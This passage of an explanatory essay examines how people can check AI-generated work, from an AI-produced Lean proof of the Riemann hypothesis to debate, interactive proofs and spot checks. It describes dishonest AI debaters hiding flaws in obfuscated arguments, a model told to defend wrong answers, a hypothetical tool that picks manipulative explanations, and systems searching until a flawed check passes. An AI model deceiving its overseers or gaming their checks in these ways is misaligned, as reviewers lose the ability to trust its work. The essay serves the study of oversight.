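Even so, a Lean certificate leaves out much of what mathematicians want from a proof. Alex Kontorovich, a mathematician at Rutgers University, told the Associated Press that someone who finishes reading a traditional proof should deeply understand why the result is true. HeadTopics' *Mathematician Claims AI Claude Solved Riemann Hypothesis* reports that he answered "Not yet" when asked, in effect, whether he understood this one. He still thought that a proof good enough for the computer would very probably satisfy him too.

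Terence Tao, a Fields medalist, described this situation three months before it arose. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) divides the solution of a problem into five stages: generating a proof, verifying it, explaining it clearly, having the community digest and accept it, and incorporating it into the standard theory in its most natural form. Tao expects AI to speed up the first two stages so much that proofs pile up waiting for the other three. For the Riemann hypothesis, generating the proof took about six weeks and verifying it took about a day.

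The third has been slower. Tao's first impression was that the proof used the full power of modern work on the Langlands program, a web of conjectures linking distant areas of mathematics. According to Superinteressante's *Por que os matemáticos ainda não conseguem ler a prova de Riemann*, he has also written that a machine's proof can be entirely correct and still lack the "penumbra" of insight that a person gains while working one out. People who struggle with a problem learn which approaches fail and which steps are hard, and they usually pass some of this on to the reader. Only one of Alpöge's 175,187 files contained any comments.

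Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo began writing a guide to the proof with help from several AI systems. The second version, dated November 22, ran to 265 pages, and a central step still depended on 13 assumptions that the guide did not prove. Rubinstein has since set out the basic argument in 15 steps. One central idea, as Root.cz describes it, is to construct mathematical objects that must be highly divisible but cannot be very large. The conflict between these requirements leads to the exponent 1/2. A reader who understands this has a first idea of why the theorem is true but could not use it to verify any of the files.

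### Shorter proofs

An unreadable proof may be long only because nobody has tidied it. A volunteer project found that the final argument takes up 6.6% of Alpöge's code and that the rest builds the tools it needs. Deleting unused code removed only about 8%, and the trimmed version would not compile. But on November 25, the Anthropic researcher Luke Sernau and colleagues released a version with about 76,000 lines, along with a more readable one of about 300,000. Working with Claude, Sernau had expanded the definitions into one long proof, looked for simplifications across the old file boundaries, and condensed it again. Some parts needed new arguments.

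The kernels could confirm that both versions prove the same main results, despite the drastic rewriting. But IT之家's *黎曼猜想 AI 证明代码暴砍 99.5%* notes Sernau's warning that no mathematician had yet read the short version through. Shortening the proof had made it easier to study, but had not yet led anyone to understand it.

Sometimes a person can find the idea in a machine's proof and discard most of the rest. In the fall of 2026 OpenAI released AI-generated proofs of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which says only that the real parts of the Riemann zeta function's zeros never exceed some fixed number below 1. *A Quasi-Riemann Is Not the Riemann* (kwnorton, 2026) gives that number as 7/8 in one manuscript and 11/12 in the other. Maksym Radziwiłł of New York University called the papers horribly written. Within weeks he said he had reduced a 49-page argument to half a page. Shortening a proof that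 much requires understanding which steps matter.

Conversely, experts sometimes understand a proof that nobody has verified. A 940-page manuscript by Alessandro Masullo, written without AI, appeared on the same day as Alpöge's announcement and also aims to prove the hypothesis. Brian Conrad of Stanford University, Masullo's doctoral adviser, had examined it for months and considered it credible, with no major gaps. Many other specialists preferred to wait, partly because an earlier attempt by Masullo had failed. Mathematicians remained undecided about his proof, even though they accepted the unread one within a day.

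### Is an unreadable proof an answer?

Some mathematicians would not accept a proof that nobody has read, at least not yet. Tao proposes that authors not publish a result unless they can give a clear, expert-level talk about it, and he calls a proof that no human can properly explain "incomplete, even if it has been formally verified." Conrad called it "completely outrageous" that Alpöge had released a proof he did not fully understand. *Navigating the AI crisis* (2026) argues that AI can assert new truths while adding almost nothing to people's collective understanding.

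The economist Filipe Campante goes further and asks whether a theorem has been proved at all if no human can understand the proof. He was writing about an AI-generated solution to another famous problem, Navier-Stokes in fluid dynamics, while mathematicians were struggling to verify it. He has doubts because mathematics depends on other people being able to confirm that a proof is correct. That reason supports accepting Alpöge's proof, since anyone with a suitable computer can confirm it.

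Tao's objection still holds even if the theorem is true, because it is about the purpose of mathematics. If that purpose is to help people think more clearly, a certificate does little to serve it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, also requires more than a correct proof. The proof must be published, at least two years must pass, and mathematicians must generally accept it.

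The missing understanding matters more for some uses of the result than for others. A mathematician who has shown that another claim follows from the Riemann hypothesis can now treat that claim as proved without reading the code. But a mathematician who wants to adapt the method to a new problem cannot do so until somebody explains it. Ferreira saw the same weakness in following guidance without knowing why it works.

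### What made verification possible

In his October lecture *Math 2.0*, Tao (2026) pointed out that proofs are unusual because they can be verified objectively. Mathematicians disagree about which results are interesting, but they broadly agree on what counts as a correct proof, and they need no outside data to check one. People could verify the Riemann proof without understanding it because they had a complete set of rules for correctness and a checker they could trust to apply them.

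The grid company has neither for its 40-step plan. It could get part of the way by having its engineers write a mathematical model of the grid and asking the AI system for a Lean proof that, under the plan, no line in the model ever carries too much current. If the kernels accepted the proof, the company would know that this was true of the model, even though nobody can explain 4 of the plan's steps. The proof would rule out mistakes in the reasoning, but not in the model. Mathematicians could confirm that Lean's version of the Riemann hypothesis was the right one by reading a few definitions, but someone would have to measure a real relay to learn whether it waits as long as the model assumes.

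## When do checks on the parts establish the whole?

Mathematicians accepted 17 million lines of Lean code because programs had checked every inference separately. The grid company's engineers have also checked their plan piece by piece, but approving 30 of its steps tells them much less. Separate checks establish the whole when four conditions hold, and a Lean proof meets all of them:

- The goal is exactly specified, so that anyone can tell whether a result meets it.
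- The list of parts to check is complete.
- If every part on the list is correct, the whole must be correct.
- A check that has passed stays valid when other parts change.

The grid plan currently meets none of them. The goal of "fewer blackouts" does not specify whether one long outage is worse than ten short ones. The 40 steps list everything the plan changes, but they omit other things it depends on, such as the settings of relays it leaves alone. Two relays with sensible delays can still disconnect their lines at the same moment, so correct steps do not guarantee a correct plan. Whether a delay is safe also depends on the delays around it, so changing one step can invalidate the check on another.

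The company could repair some of this by adopting a precise goal, such as that no line carries more than its rated current after any single fault. It could also check every pair of steps and add any interactions it finds to the list. But 40 steps form 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three, and the engineers would still need a reason to believe that no group larger than a pair causes trouble. They may have one for some steps, for example if two relays protect networks that share no line.

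### Checks that go out of date

*Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (Alglave and Cousot, 2026) examines how later changes undermine a check. In its main example, an AI agent helps a woman named Oma renew her passport. The agent checks her draft application and records that it is ready. Oma then edits a required field. The agent's record is still true of the old draft, but it does not justify submitting the new one.

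In a worked version of the example, a faulty rule counts the new draft as ready because the old draft passed its checks. To prevent this, Alglave and Cousot propose a safeguard that examines every action before the agent takes it. The safeguard requires, among other things, evidence about the current draft, so it blocks the action.

The grid engineers could do something similar by recording which other settings each approval assumed. If the AI system then revised step 12, they would reopen every approval that relied on the old version. This saves work only if most steps depend on few others. If every delay depends on every other, the engineers would have to recheck all of them after each revision.

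Alglave and Cousot also prove a limit on any such safeguard. If two states of the world call for opposite decisions but the available instruments cannot distinguish them, no safeguard can decide correctly in both, and a cautious one must refuse in both. The company faces this problem if its sensors cannot tell a healthy relay from one that sticks under heavy load. People must also supply the safeguard's rules and its knowledge of the domain, so it can detect that a required check is out of date, but not that the company forgot to require one.

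### Spot-checking

Even if all four conditions hold, the list may be too long to check in full. Suppose a plan must satisfy 1,000 requirements and violates one of them. An engineer who checks 100 requirements at random has a 10% chance of finding the violation, and would need to check 950 to have a 95% chance. Finding no violations in 100 checks is good evidence that violations are uncommon, but very weak evidence that there are none.

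A spot check is much more likely to catch a single error if that error shows up in many places. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, give the example of multiplying two matrices (tables of numbers), A and B, to get a third, C, with 20 rows and 20 columns. If one of C's 400 entries is wrong, a reviewer who recomputes one entry at random has a 1 in 400 chance of finding the error.

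A method that Rusins Freivalds published in 1977 does much better. The reviewer picks a random column of zeros and ones, multiplies it by B and then by A, and compares the result with the same column multiplied by C. If C is correct, the two results always match. If any entry is wrong, they differ at least half the time. This is because the random column selects which entries in each row to add, so a wrong entry has an even chance of being included. Whatever other entries the sum includes, it cannot be correct both with the wrong entry and without it. The probability that ten such checks all miss the error is at most 1 in 1,024.

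In the early 1990s, computer scientists proved that anyone can rewrite a formal proof as a *probabilistically checkable proof*, which a checker tests by reading only a few randomly chosen places. A correct proof passes every test, while any attempted proof of a false claim, however cleverly written, fails at least half of the possible tests.

The rewriting relies on codes that spread each piece of information over the whole text. For example, a list of 1,000 numbers can be encoded using a polynomial of degree below 1,000 (a sum of powers of x up to x⁹⁹⁹, each multiplied by some number). Exactly one such polynomial takes the listed values at the points 1 to 1,000, and the code consists of its values at 2,000 points. Two different polynomials of this kind can agree at no more than 999 points, so changing one number in the list changes more than half of the values in the code. Further tests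 confirm that the values come from a single polynomial and that the encoded steps follow the rules of proof.

This works because mathematical rules tie each place in the rewritten text to the others. Nothing similar ties together separate facts about the world. If one of 1,000 relays has a longer delay than the one on its label, checking the other 999 won't reveal the fault. Like a Lean proof, a probabilistically checkable proof can therefore cover the company's model of the grid but not the grid itself.

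The general obstacle is that some computations must consult a source whose workings the checker cannot see, such as human judgment or an outside database (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026, *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*). The classical results on proof checking do not carry over to these computations, and researchers have shown that no method can check all of them efficiently.

*Robust* computations are an exception. Their results stay the same even if a small share of the outside answers are wrong, so a false result requires many wrong answers, and a small random sample will probably include one. If more than 10% of the answers must be wrong to change a result, checking 50 answers at random will expose a false result over 99% of the time.

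Guan and colleagues combine such sampling with an encoded proof that the rest of the computation is correct. Their checker also saves the AI model's state and returns to it after every question, so the model cannot adapt one answer to fit another. In their experiment, the outside source was a program that recognizes handwritten digits. The checker called it about 76 times to verify computations that had called it up to 67 million times.

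A grid plan would qualify only if it still worked when a fair share of the facts behind it were wrong. A forecast of total demand may meet this condition, because it adds up the demand of millions of customers. Protection against blackouts is unlikely to meet it, because a single overloaded line can start one.

### Questioning the system that made the claim

Zhang and colleagues apply random checks to a conversation between a person and a large language model (LLM). They build on *interactive proofs*, in which a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a weaker verifier. In their version the LLM is the prover and the person is the verifier. Unlike the verifier in the classical theory, the person can make mistakes.

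The running example is a conference organizer who wants to know whether an LLM's schedule contains any conflicts. Before the conversation starts, the organizer freezes the schedule and writes a complete list of requirements, such as that no speaker is in two overlapping sessions. In each round, the organizer draws a requirement at random, asks the LLM for the relevant entries, and compares them with the original records. The organizer rejects the schedule at the first failed check. Each passed check adds evidence, and the organizer accepts the schedule once the evidence reaches a threshold set in advance. If the rounds run out first, the organizer rejects the schedule.

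The strength of a check depends on two numbers. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a check that the person carries out correctly, and let c be the lowest chance that the person does carry it out correctly. A false claim then passes a round with a probability of at most

q̄ = 1 − c(1 − q).

The evidence starts at 1, and each passed check multiplies it by 1/q̄. If the person accepts only when the evidence reaches 1/δ, the chance of ever accepting a false claim is at most δ, whatever the LLM outputs. With a threshold of 20, a false claim would be accepted at most 5% of the time, but an accepted claim is not necessarily 95% likely to be true.

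A second bound concerns true claims. Let a be the lowest chance that an honest LLM gives an adequate answer in a given round. If a and c are the same in every round and reaching the threshold takes K rounds, the person accepts a true claim with a probability of at least (ac)ᴷ. This guarantee weakens with every round because the LLM may cite the wrong record or the person may misread the right one. If both succeed in 98% of rounds, the guarantee is about 90% after 5 rounds and 36% after 50. More checks therefore protect against false claims but increase the risk of rejecting true ones.

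In the matrix example, Zhang and colleagues want to accept at most 5% of false claims and at least 90% of true ones. Under their assumptions about how reliable the person and the LLM are, five rounds of Freivalds's check meet both targets. Four rounds would let through too many false claims, and six would reject too many true ones. For some other tasks, no number of rounds is satisfactory.

The schedule is much harder to check. Ten sessions create 100 requirements, and if only one of them fails, a random draw has a 1% chance of picking it. If the organizer carries out 90% of checks correctly, the schedule must pass 332 checks before the risk of accepting a false claim falls below 5%. That rises to 1,663 if only a fifth of the questions are random and the rest follow up on the conversation. With that error rate, even a correct schedule is guaranteed only a negligible chance of passing so many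 checks. Checking all 100 requirements once would be faster and, if the organizer made no mistakes, would settle whether the schedule is correct.

The same is true of the grid plan's 780 pairs of steps. If one pair were dangerous, even an engineer who never made a mistake would need more than 2,300 random checks to reach the 5% limit, so checking every pair would be better. Random checks save effort only when each has a good chance of exposing an error.

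Zhang and colleagues ran simulations, without human participants, in which one LLM defended an answer and a second LLM questioned it. On 198 difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 questioned Claude Sonnet 4.6. The answers that Haiku accepted without revision were right 93.5% of the time, compared with 51.1% for the rest. On harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, however, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers unchanged and only 25% of its right ones. In a separate test on the science questions, the researchers told Sonnet to defend wrong answers, and Haiku accepted 6% to 9% of them.

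These results cannot show how reliably people carry out checks. They also do not test the two bounds, because Haiku did not follow the protocol. It challenged whatever looked weakest, without prescribed checks or an evidence threshold.

### A flaw that everyone knows about and nobody can find

*Debate* is a form of scalable oversight (methods by which a weaker judge can evaluate the work of a more capable AI system) based on the idea that an AI system might be better placed than a person to find the flaw in a long argument. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers. One breaks its argument into smaller claims, the other picks a claim to dispute, and they repeat this until the disputed claim is simple enough for a human judge to decide. The judge never has to read the whole argument. This matters because, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, an argument that an AI system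 can state briefly may be impossibly long in a form that people can judge.

However, after testing the method with human debaters and judges, Barnes and Christiano reported in *Debate update* (2020) that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. They called this the *obfuscated arguments problem*.

Suppose, for example, that a debater claims a certain 617-digit number is prime. Both debaters know this is false, because a quick test shows that the number is not prime. But the test does not reveal the factors, and nobody has a practical way to find them for a number this large. Any number that is not prime has a factor between 2 and its square root, so the dishonest debater divides that interval into 1,000 ranges and claims of each one that it contains no factor.

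The honest debater knows that at least one of the 1,000 claims is false but cannot tell which. If the honest debater guesses one, the dishonest debater divides the range it covers into 1,000 smaller ones, and so on. The judge will almost certainly end up checking a range that contains no factor, so the dishonest debater will win.

The judge cannot solve this by siding with whoever insists that there is a flaw somewhere, because a dishonest debater can say the same about a long, correct argument. Almost every step in the flawed argument is right too, so the judge can tell the two apart only by checking a large share of the steps, which debate was supposed to avoid.

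Barnes and Christiano concede that the factor example is too simple to fool a careful judge. The honest debater could explain that factors are hard to find, so failing to point to one proves little. But Barnes and Christiano built flawed arguments without such an obvious weakness for all the physics questions they were studying, including one about icebergs. Their method is to pick a related claim that has about an even chance of being true if the debater's answer is wrong, argue from it to the answer, and then defend that claim in the same way. After many repetitions the argument probably contains a false assumption, but even its author does not know where it is.

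They conclude that people can trust a long argument only if random checks would find its flaws. This requires that the argument either be small enough or fail only when it has many flaws. They also believe that many important decisions cannot be justified by such arguments.

The grid company's directors could easily face an obfuscated argument. Suppose the AI system defends its plan by claiming that it prevents a blackout in each of 100,000 combinations of weather, demand and equipment failure. An experienced engineer replies that the grid has too little spare capacity for the plan to work in all of them, but cannot name one where it fails. The directors could check a few dozen combinations, find every claim correct, and still learn almost nothing about which side is right. They would do better to examine the engineer's general argument about capacity.

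### Letting the critic be uncertain

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) changes the rules so that the honest side no longer has to find the flaw. One AI system, the prover, breaks a claim into subclaims. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether the estimator's probability is too high or too low. That subclaim becomes the topic of the next round, and in the last round a human judge decides a simple question directly. The prover gains only if it is right about the direction of the error, and it gains more when the error is larger.

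In the factor example, suppose the prover starts with ten ranges and neither side has located the one that contains the factor. The estimator can assign each of the ten claims a 10% chance of being false and specify that exactly one is false, which implies that the overall claim is false. To gain much, the prover would have to point to a range where the estimator is badly wrong, which it cannot do without locating the factor. It will probably pick a range without the factor, where the estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover divides that range again, the next error is likely to be smaller still.

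Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest estimator can keep a dishonest prover's average winnings low with only moderately more computing power than the prover, even if the argument is obfuscated. They also prove that an honest prover can win against any estimator, but only if it knows the answers to its own subclaims and its argument is *stable*.

An argument is stable if small doubts about its subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about its conclusion. More exactly, an argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ × ε when each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, for every ε and every way the errors might occur together. A lower ρ means a more stable argument.

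An earlier version of the paper defined stability using conditional probabilities, meaning the probability of one subclaim given others, and this made its main theorem wrong. Three of the six authors found the error and repaired the proof. The July 2026 version uses the probability of each subclaim on its own.

The paper gives the example of a drug that two-thirds of studies find effective. Overturning the majority would take errors in a quarter of the favorable studies, so ρ is 4. An argument that fails if any of its 40 steps is wrong is far more delicate, with a ρ of 40. An estimator could give each step a 97.5% chance of being right and still claim that exactly one is wrong, which would make the conclusion certain to fail. If all 40 steps are right, each estimate is off by only 2.5 percentage points, and an honest prover gains little by disputing any of them.

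The protocol cannot distinguish a correct but unstable argument from an obfuscated false one, so it has to reject both. Many mathematical proofs are unstable because they fail if any step does. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters might prove mathematical subclaims in Lean and use the new protocol for claims that rest on uncertain evidence.

An honest prover needs only one stable argument for a conclusion, even if every other argument for it is unstable. The grid company could therefore ask for an argument for its plan that rests on many separate trials and simulations. Such an argument could be stable because most of the trials and simulations would have to be misleading for the conclusion to be false, whereas an argument that all 40 settings are exactly right would be unstable.

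Even then, the protocol would not certify this particular plan. Its guarantees hold on average over many questions, because it is designed to reward AI systems for honest answers during training. They also assume that the human judgment in the last round is correct. The paper is purely theoretical and does not measure how often real arguments are stable.

### Judges who see one step

Methods that split an argument into pieces also depend on people judging the pieces well. The research organization Ought (2020) tested this in an experiment on *factored evaluation*, in which each judge sees only one step of an argument.

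In each trial, an expert read a movie review by the critic Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was clearly true or clearly false. The expert built a case for the claim, true or false, using subclaims and quotations from the review. A second expert added quotations that might undermine each step. Judges who had not seen the review rated single steps. Some saw a subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the claim was to be true if all the subclaims were. At least four people judged each step, and the method accepted a claim only if every step passed.

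Ought analyzed 49 claims, of which 24 were true, using 2,722 judgments. Judges who saw only the main claim did no better than chance. With full arguments, which averaged about four steps, the method accepted only 1 of the 25 false claims, but it also rejected 14 of the 24 true ones.

Even this result depends on settings the researchers chose after seeing the data. They picked the method of combining judges' ratings, and the rating a step needed to pass, that worked best. With other reasonable settings, 40% of the accepted claims were false. Judges also disagreed widely about the same step, even though the arguments were far shorter than a 40-step plan.

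The errors show what judges miss when they see only one step. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations included "rich kids" and "slumming brats," which sound like descriptions of teenagers. The reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, but the evidence for this was scattered through the review, and no short quotation could convey it. In another case, four subclaims about a film banned in China seemed to show that the reviewer was glad its political statement had reached the world, but the reviewer was actually glad about its artistic treatment of history. The judges did not notice that none of the subclaims supported the part of the claim about what the reviewer was glad about.

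Ought examined nine false claims that the method accepted under one choice of settings. In eight, judges had not noticed that key evidence was missing. The grid engineers could make the same mistake. An engineer who reviews one relay setting can see whether the reasons given for it are good, but may not notice that nobody has considered the relay next to it.

Ought expected better results from larger arguments broken into simpler steps. Zhang and colleagues note that nobody has tested whether people can reliably carry out the checks in their protocol. They propose an experiment in which some reviewers check a claim as a whole, others check fixed pieces of evidence, and others can ask an LLM for the pieces they want. All reviewers would have the same total time, so the comparison would show whether smaller steps help enough to make up for the extra chances of error.

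## Is it easier to check a plan than to make one?

The grid company's engineers could not have written the 40-step plan, so when they review it, they assume that judging a plan takes less knowledge than making one. People make the same assumption whenever they hire an architect or a surgeon. Writers on AI risk have argued since at least 2012 about whether it holds for plans that AI systems make.

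### Software that only gives advice

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, reviewed the Singularity Institute, the research group where Yudkowsky worked. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012), he criticized the institute for neglecting a simple safeguard, building AI as a *tool* instead of an *agent*. Both begin by calculating which action would score best on some measure. An agent then carries out that action, while a tool shows it to the user along with its probable results and other high-scoring actions. His example was Google Maps, which displays the best route it has found and lets the driver choose another. He saw no reason to expect such a program to trick anyone.

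The company is using its AI system as a tool in this sense, since people decide whether to act on what the system proposes. That protects the region only if people can judge the proposal. *Reply to Holden on 'Tool AI'* (Yudkowsky, 2012) argues that they often can't. If a player asks the chess computer Deep Blue why a pawn should move, the full answer is a search through billions of possible sequences of moves. If a tool names a DNA sequence and predicts that the resulting protein will cure cancer, people can't verify even that the protein will fold into the predicted shape.

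Developers could require the tool to propose only plans that people understand. Yudkowsky replied that the tool would then choose its explanations for their effect on the reader, and gave an example from a reader's comment. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The tool answers that the patient is certain to die soon. The patient despairs and ends their life, so the explanation itself gets rid of the disease at no cost.

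A laboratory can make the protein and measure its shape before anyone takes it as a drug, so the protein example is weaker than it looks. It shows that people cannot judge some proposals by reading them, but it doesn't show whether they can judge those proposals by experiment. The company has a harder problem than the laboratory, because it can fully test a plan for the whole region only by carrying it out.

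### An argument that powerful plans cannot be checked

Yudkowsky gave the objection a more general form in "AGI Ruin" (2022), a long list of reasons to expect advanced AI to end in catastrophe. Points 28 to 30 of the list make up a single argument, with three premises:

- An AI system that is better than people in some domain considers options that they do not, so they cannot check everything it considered or foresee everything its output will do.
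- The output takes effect through the real world, which people only partly understand, so they cannot tell from the output alone whether the effects will be good.
- A plan that achieves something people could not already achieve relies on something they did not know. At the least, they did not know that these actions would lead to this result.

Yudkowsky concludes that people cannot work out all the results of a plan that relies on facts they don't know, so they cannot evaluate it. He applies this to plans powerful enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous AI, and holds that people could not check any such plan and then safely use it.

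However, people can sometimes confirm a fact they did not know. Someone who has forgotten the combination of a safe could not have written the instruction "31, 7, 22," but can check it in seconds by turning the dial. The conclusion therefore holds only for plans that rely on facts people cannot confirm in time, even after being told them. It also concerns *all* the results of a plan, whereas the company mainly needs to rule out serious harm. This second limit is less reassuring than the first, because a rare but serious harm is among the easiest results to miss.

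In the comments under the list, Yudkowsky challenged readers to name a plan that was both powerful enough and checkable. One suggested asking the AI for a design tool instead of a design. People could test the tool's predictions one at a time and then do the designing themselves. Similarly, the grid company could ask for a better simulator instead of a plan, and compare the simulator's predictions with its records of past faults. Its engineers would then know why they had chosen each setting, although they would still depend on the simulator for conditions the records do not cover.

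### The case that checking is easier

The best-known support for the view that checking is easier comes from computer science. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, meaning in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which every "yes" answer has a proof that a computer can check quickly. For example, finding the factors of a 617-digit number may be impractical, but anyone given the factors can multiply them and compare the result with the original number. Most computer scientists have long believed that P and NP are different. If so, some problems have solutions that are easy to check, but no method can always solve those problems quickly.

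*Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (Leike, 2023) extended the idea well beyond mathematics. Spectators can tell who is winning a match they could not play in, and buyers can choose between smartphones they could not build. A programmer who might never have found a bug can confirm it once someone points to the line and gives an input that triggers it. Leike allowed for exceptions, such as encryption, which is easier to apply than to break, but he expected the principle to hold for academic research, including AI safety research.

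Leike proposed that people who cannot evaluate a task alone use an AI assistant trained on tasks they can evaluate. Together they could then train a second assistant for harder tasks, and so on. He conceded that people may not know when a task is beyond what they can trust an assistant with, and that an AI system might recognize this first. He also doubted that anyone has a good way to tell which economic policies are good. Re-timing a grid is more like setting economic policy than choosing a phone, because the results take time to appear and have many causes.

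Paul Christiano, one of the researchers who identified the obfuscated arguments problem, argues from everyday delegation that checking work is generally easier than doing it. Reviewing a paper, for example, is easier than writing one, and investigators often catch fraud with a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (Wentworth, 2024) attributes most of Wentworth's disagreement with Christiano about AI to this view. If checking is generally easy, people can hand work to AI systems, which can hand parts of it to other AI systems, with someone checking at every level. Wentworth thinks each level would instead add errors that nobody notices.

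### Programs that halt

Wentworth objects that the comparison with P and NP assumes what it is supposed to show. NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so even if P and NP differ, it doesn't follow that checking is easier than solving for problems outside NP. He gives an example where making is easier than checking. Writing a computer program that eventually halts is easy, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it halts.

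Christiano replied that a customer does not have to judge every possible program. If the supplier delivers one that is too complicated to assess, the customer can send it back and ask for a simpler one. Others added that the customer could demand a proof that the program halts, and reject any proof that was too hard to follow. These replies answer the example, but a customer who sends back everything they cannot follow gives up whatever only the difficult solutions could achieve. If the grid company returned the 4 unexplained steps for this reason, it would suffer any blackouts that those steps would have prevented.

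Wentworth was more worried about a solution that the customer wrongly believes they have understood, which is what a hostile supplier would look for. Christiano answered that even if a security hole is hard to find, people can easily confirm it once an AI reviewer points it out, and he asked for an example where they could not. Wentworth replied that the lack of known examples was very weak evidence, because people would mostly fail to notice them. Christiano suggested looking for flaws that take an hour, 10 hours or 100 hours to recognize, in fields where the truth eventually comes out. In software, for example, someone who finds a security hole can prove it exists by carrying out the attack. Christiano had also looked at entries to a contest for writing harmful code that looks innocent, and found that laypeople could recognize the trick fairly quickly once someone showed it to them.

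Another participant pointed out that confirming a flaw is different from confirming that there are none. An engineer can show that the grid plan is dangerous by finding one fault that causes a blackout under the new settings, and a simulator can demonstrate it in minutes. But no single simulation can show that the plan is safe. The company can keep finding and fixing flaws, but when the reviewers stop finding any, there may still be some they are unable to find. Christiano's argument therefore gives a strong reason to have critics attack a plan, but a much weaker reason to trust a plan that has survived their attacks.

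### Refrigerators and air conditioners

Wentworth and Leike draw opposite lessons from shopping. Wentworth lists things in his house, including a keyboard, a desk and a refrigerator. He expects that if he researched any one of them in depth, he would usually find a defect that makes his life worse and that he would gladly have paid to avoid. He would have missed it when buying the item because he did not know what to look for, and manufacturers have little reason to fix defects that buyers don't notice. His best-known example is the single-hose portable air conditioner, whose merits he and Christiano have debated at length.

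Someone who replied to Wentworth reported the opposite experience. When they learned more about popular products, they mostly found clever features they had not appreciated. They added that a buyer with little time does not need the best possible refrigerator, only one that is worth its price. Wentworth thinks research on many products could test his claim but would be expensive.

Part of this disagreement is about the standard a purchase has to meet. Leike's smartphone buyer can easily find a phone that is good enough, even if Wentworth is right that it has defects the buyer will never notice. The company would also be satisfied with a plan that only improved on its present settings, as long as the plan was free of certain rare failures, which are the hardest for a buyer to see. An unnoticed defect in the plan could cut power to a hospital, which is far more harm than a disappointing refrigerator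 does.

Wentworth also observes that many practical questions have no agreed test. He could not write down a procedure for determining which refrigerator is best by his own long-term values, so he could not check a proof that a particular model was the best. Such a proof would need a correct statement of his values, and he does not understand them well enough to recognize one.

### Experiment, proof and argument

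Some work is plainly easier to check than other work, so it may be more useful to ask why. In an essay on whether AI systems could safely take over research on AI safety, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025) thinks people are good at evaluating work when they can test it by experiment or by formal methods such as mathematical proof. Physics and biology have made steady progress, and their experts agree about a great deal. Progress is harder to judge in fields where researchers have less access to experiments, such as neuroscience and economics.

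In other fields, people can only think and argue about a claim, without ever finding out who was right. Carlsmith calls this conceptual research, and his examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debates. He accepts that thinking about such questions provides some evidence, but notes that disagreements about them are widespread and persistent. He is therefore more optimistic about handing AI systems experimental work than conceptual work. He also hopes AI systems could do a lot of experimental research on methods of oversight, which people could then use to evaluate the conceptual work.

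Carlsmith distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can examine the book or find out who wrote it. Researchers often have good evidence that a human colleague is trying to do the work well, and this makes up for gaps in their examination of the work. They may lack such evidence about an AI system.

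The grid plan contains work of each type. Engineers can test the relays by experiment and use formal proof on their model of the grid. But someone also has to decide, by argument alone, whether the measurements and the model cover every way the plan could fail. Carlsmith similarly says that the case for trusting an AI system is partly conceptual, because someone has to combine many different results into one judgment of risk. Better instruments would therefore shrink but not remove the part of the plan that rests on argument.

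### How search weakens a check

In the comments under Yudkowsky's list, one participant defended human oversight by citing the difference between P and NP. The participant argued that people who rate an AI system's work make mistakes, but other AI systems can help them by splitting up the task and writing critiques. Yudkowsky answered that if the rater is flawed, a more powerful search for highly rated answers makes the check fail.

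A third participant took this to mean that if a check never passes a bad answer, people can use any amount of computing power to find answers that pass, and trust the result. But if the check has even a small gap, a search through an enormous number of possibilities may have found it. He said the system is looking for whatever passes the check, which may differ from what people had in mind. He also doubted that checking would save much work. He recalled translators who had to correct machine translations and complained that they had to translate the whole text again to find the mistakes.

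A simple calculation shows how much damage search can do. Suppose the company is 80% confident that the AI system can produce good grid plans. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that if it can, all its plans are good, and if it cannot, they are all bad. The company's check passes 95% of good plans and 10% of bad ones. The system submits one plan, and it passes. The probability that the plan is good is then

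(0.80 × 0.95) / (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.10) ≈ 97%.

Now suppose the system can generate 50 independent candidates, run each through a copy of the check, and submit one that passes. A capable system will almost certainly find one, but so will an incapable system, because the probability that at least one of its 50 bad plans passes is 1 − 0.9⁵⁰, or about 99.5%. The company therefore learns almost nothing from seeing a passing plan, and the probability that the plan is good falls back to about 80%.

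The result depends on whether the company doubts the system or only individual plans. If it knew that four out of five of the system's plans were good and the rest bad, in random order, a passing plan would be 97% likely to be good however many candidates came before it. Searching until a plan passes removes the evidence that a pass would otherwise give about the system, which is the evidence the company most needs when it cannot judge the plan directly.

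The company can recover that evidence by asking to see the rejected candidates. Suppose the system submits the first plan that passes. If no candidates failed before it, the probability that the plan is good is 97%. If one failed, the probability is 68%, and if two failed, it is only about 10%, because a capable system would rarely fail twice. Alternatively, the company could use a stricter check. To keep the probability at 97% after 50 attempts, the check could pass only about 1 in 450 bad plans, instead of 1 in 10. The Lean kernel is meant to pass no invalid proofs, so the number of failed attempts Claude made first doesn't affect how certain a proof is.

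### The optimizer's curse

A similar problem arises when a check gives a score instead of a pass. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named it the *optimizer's curse* in 2006. People who choose the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to turn out worse than estimated, even if each option's estimate is unbiased.

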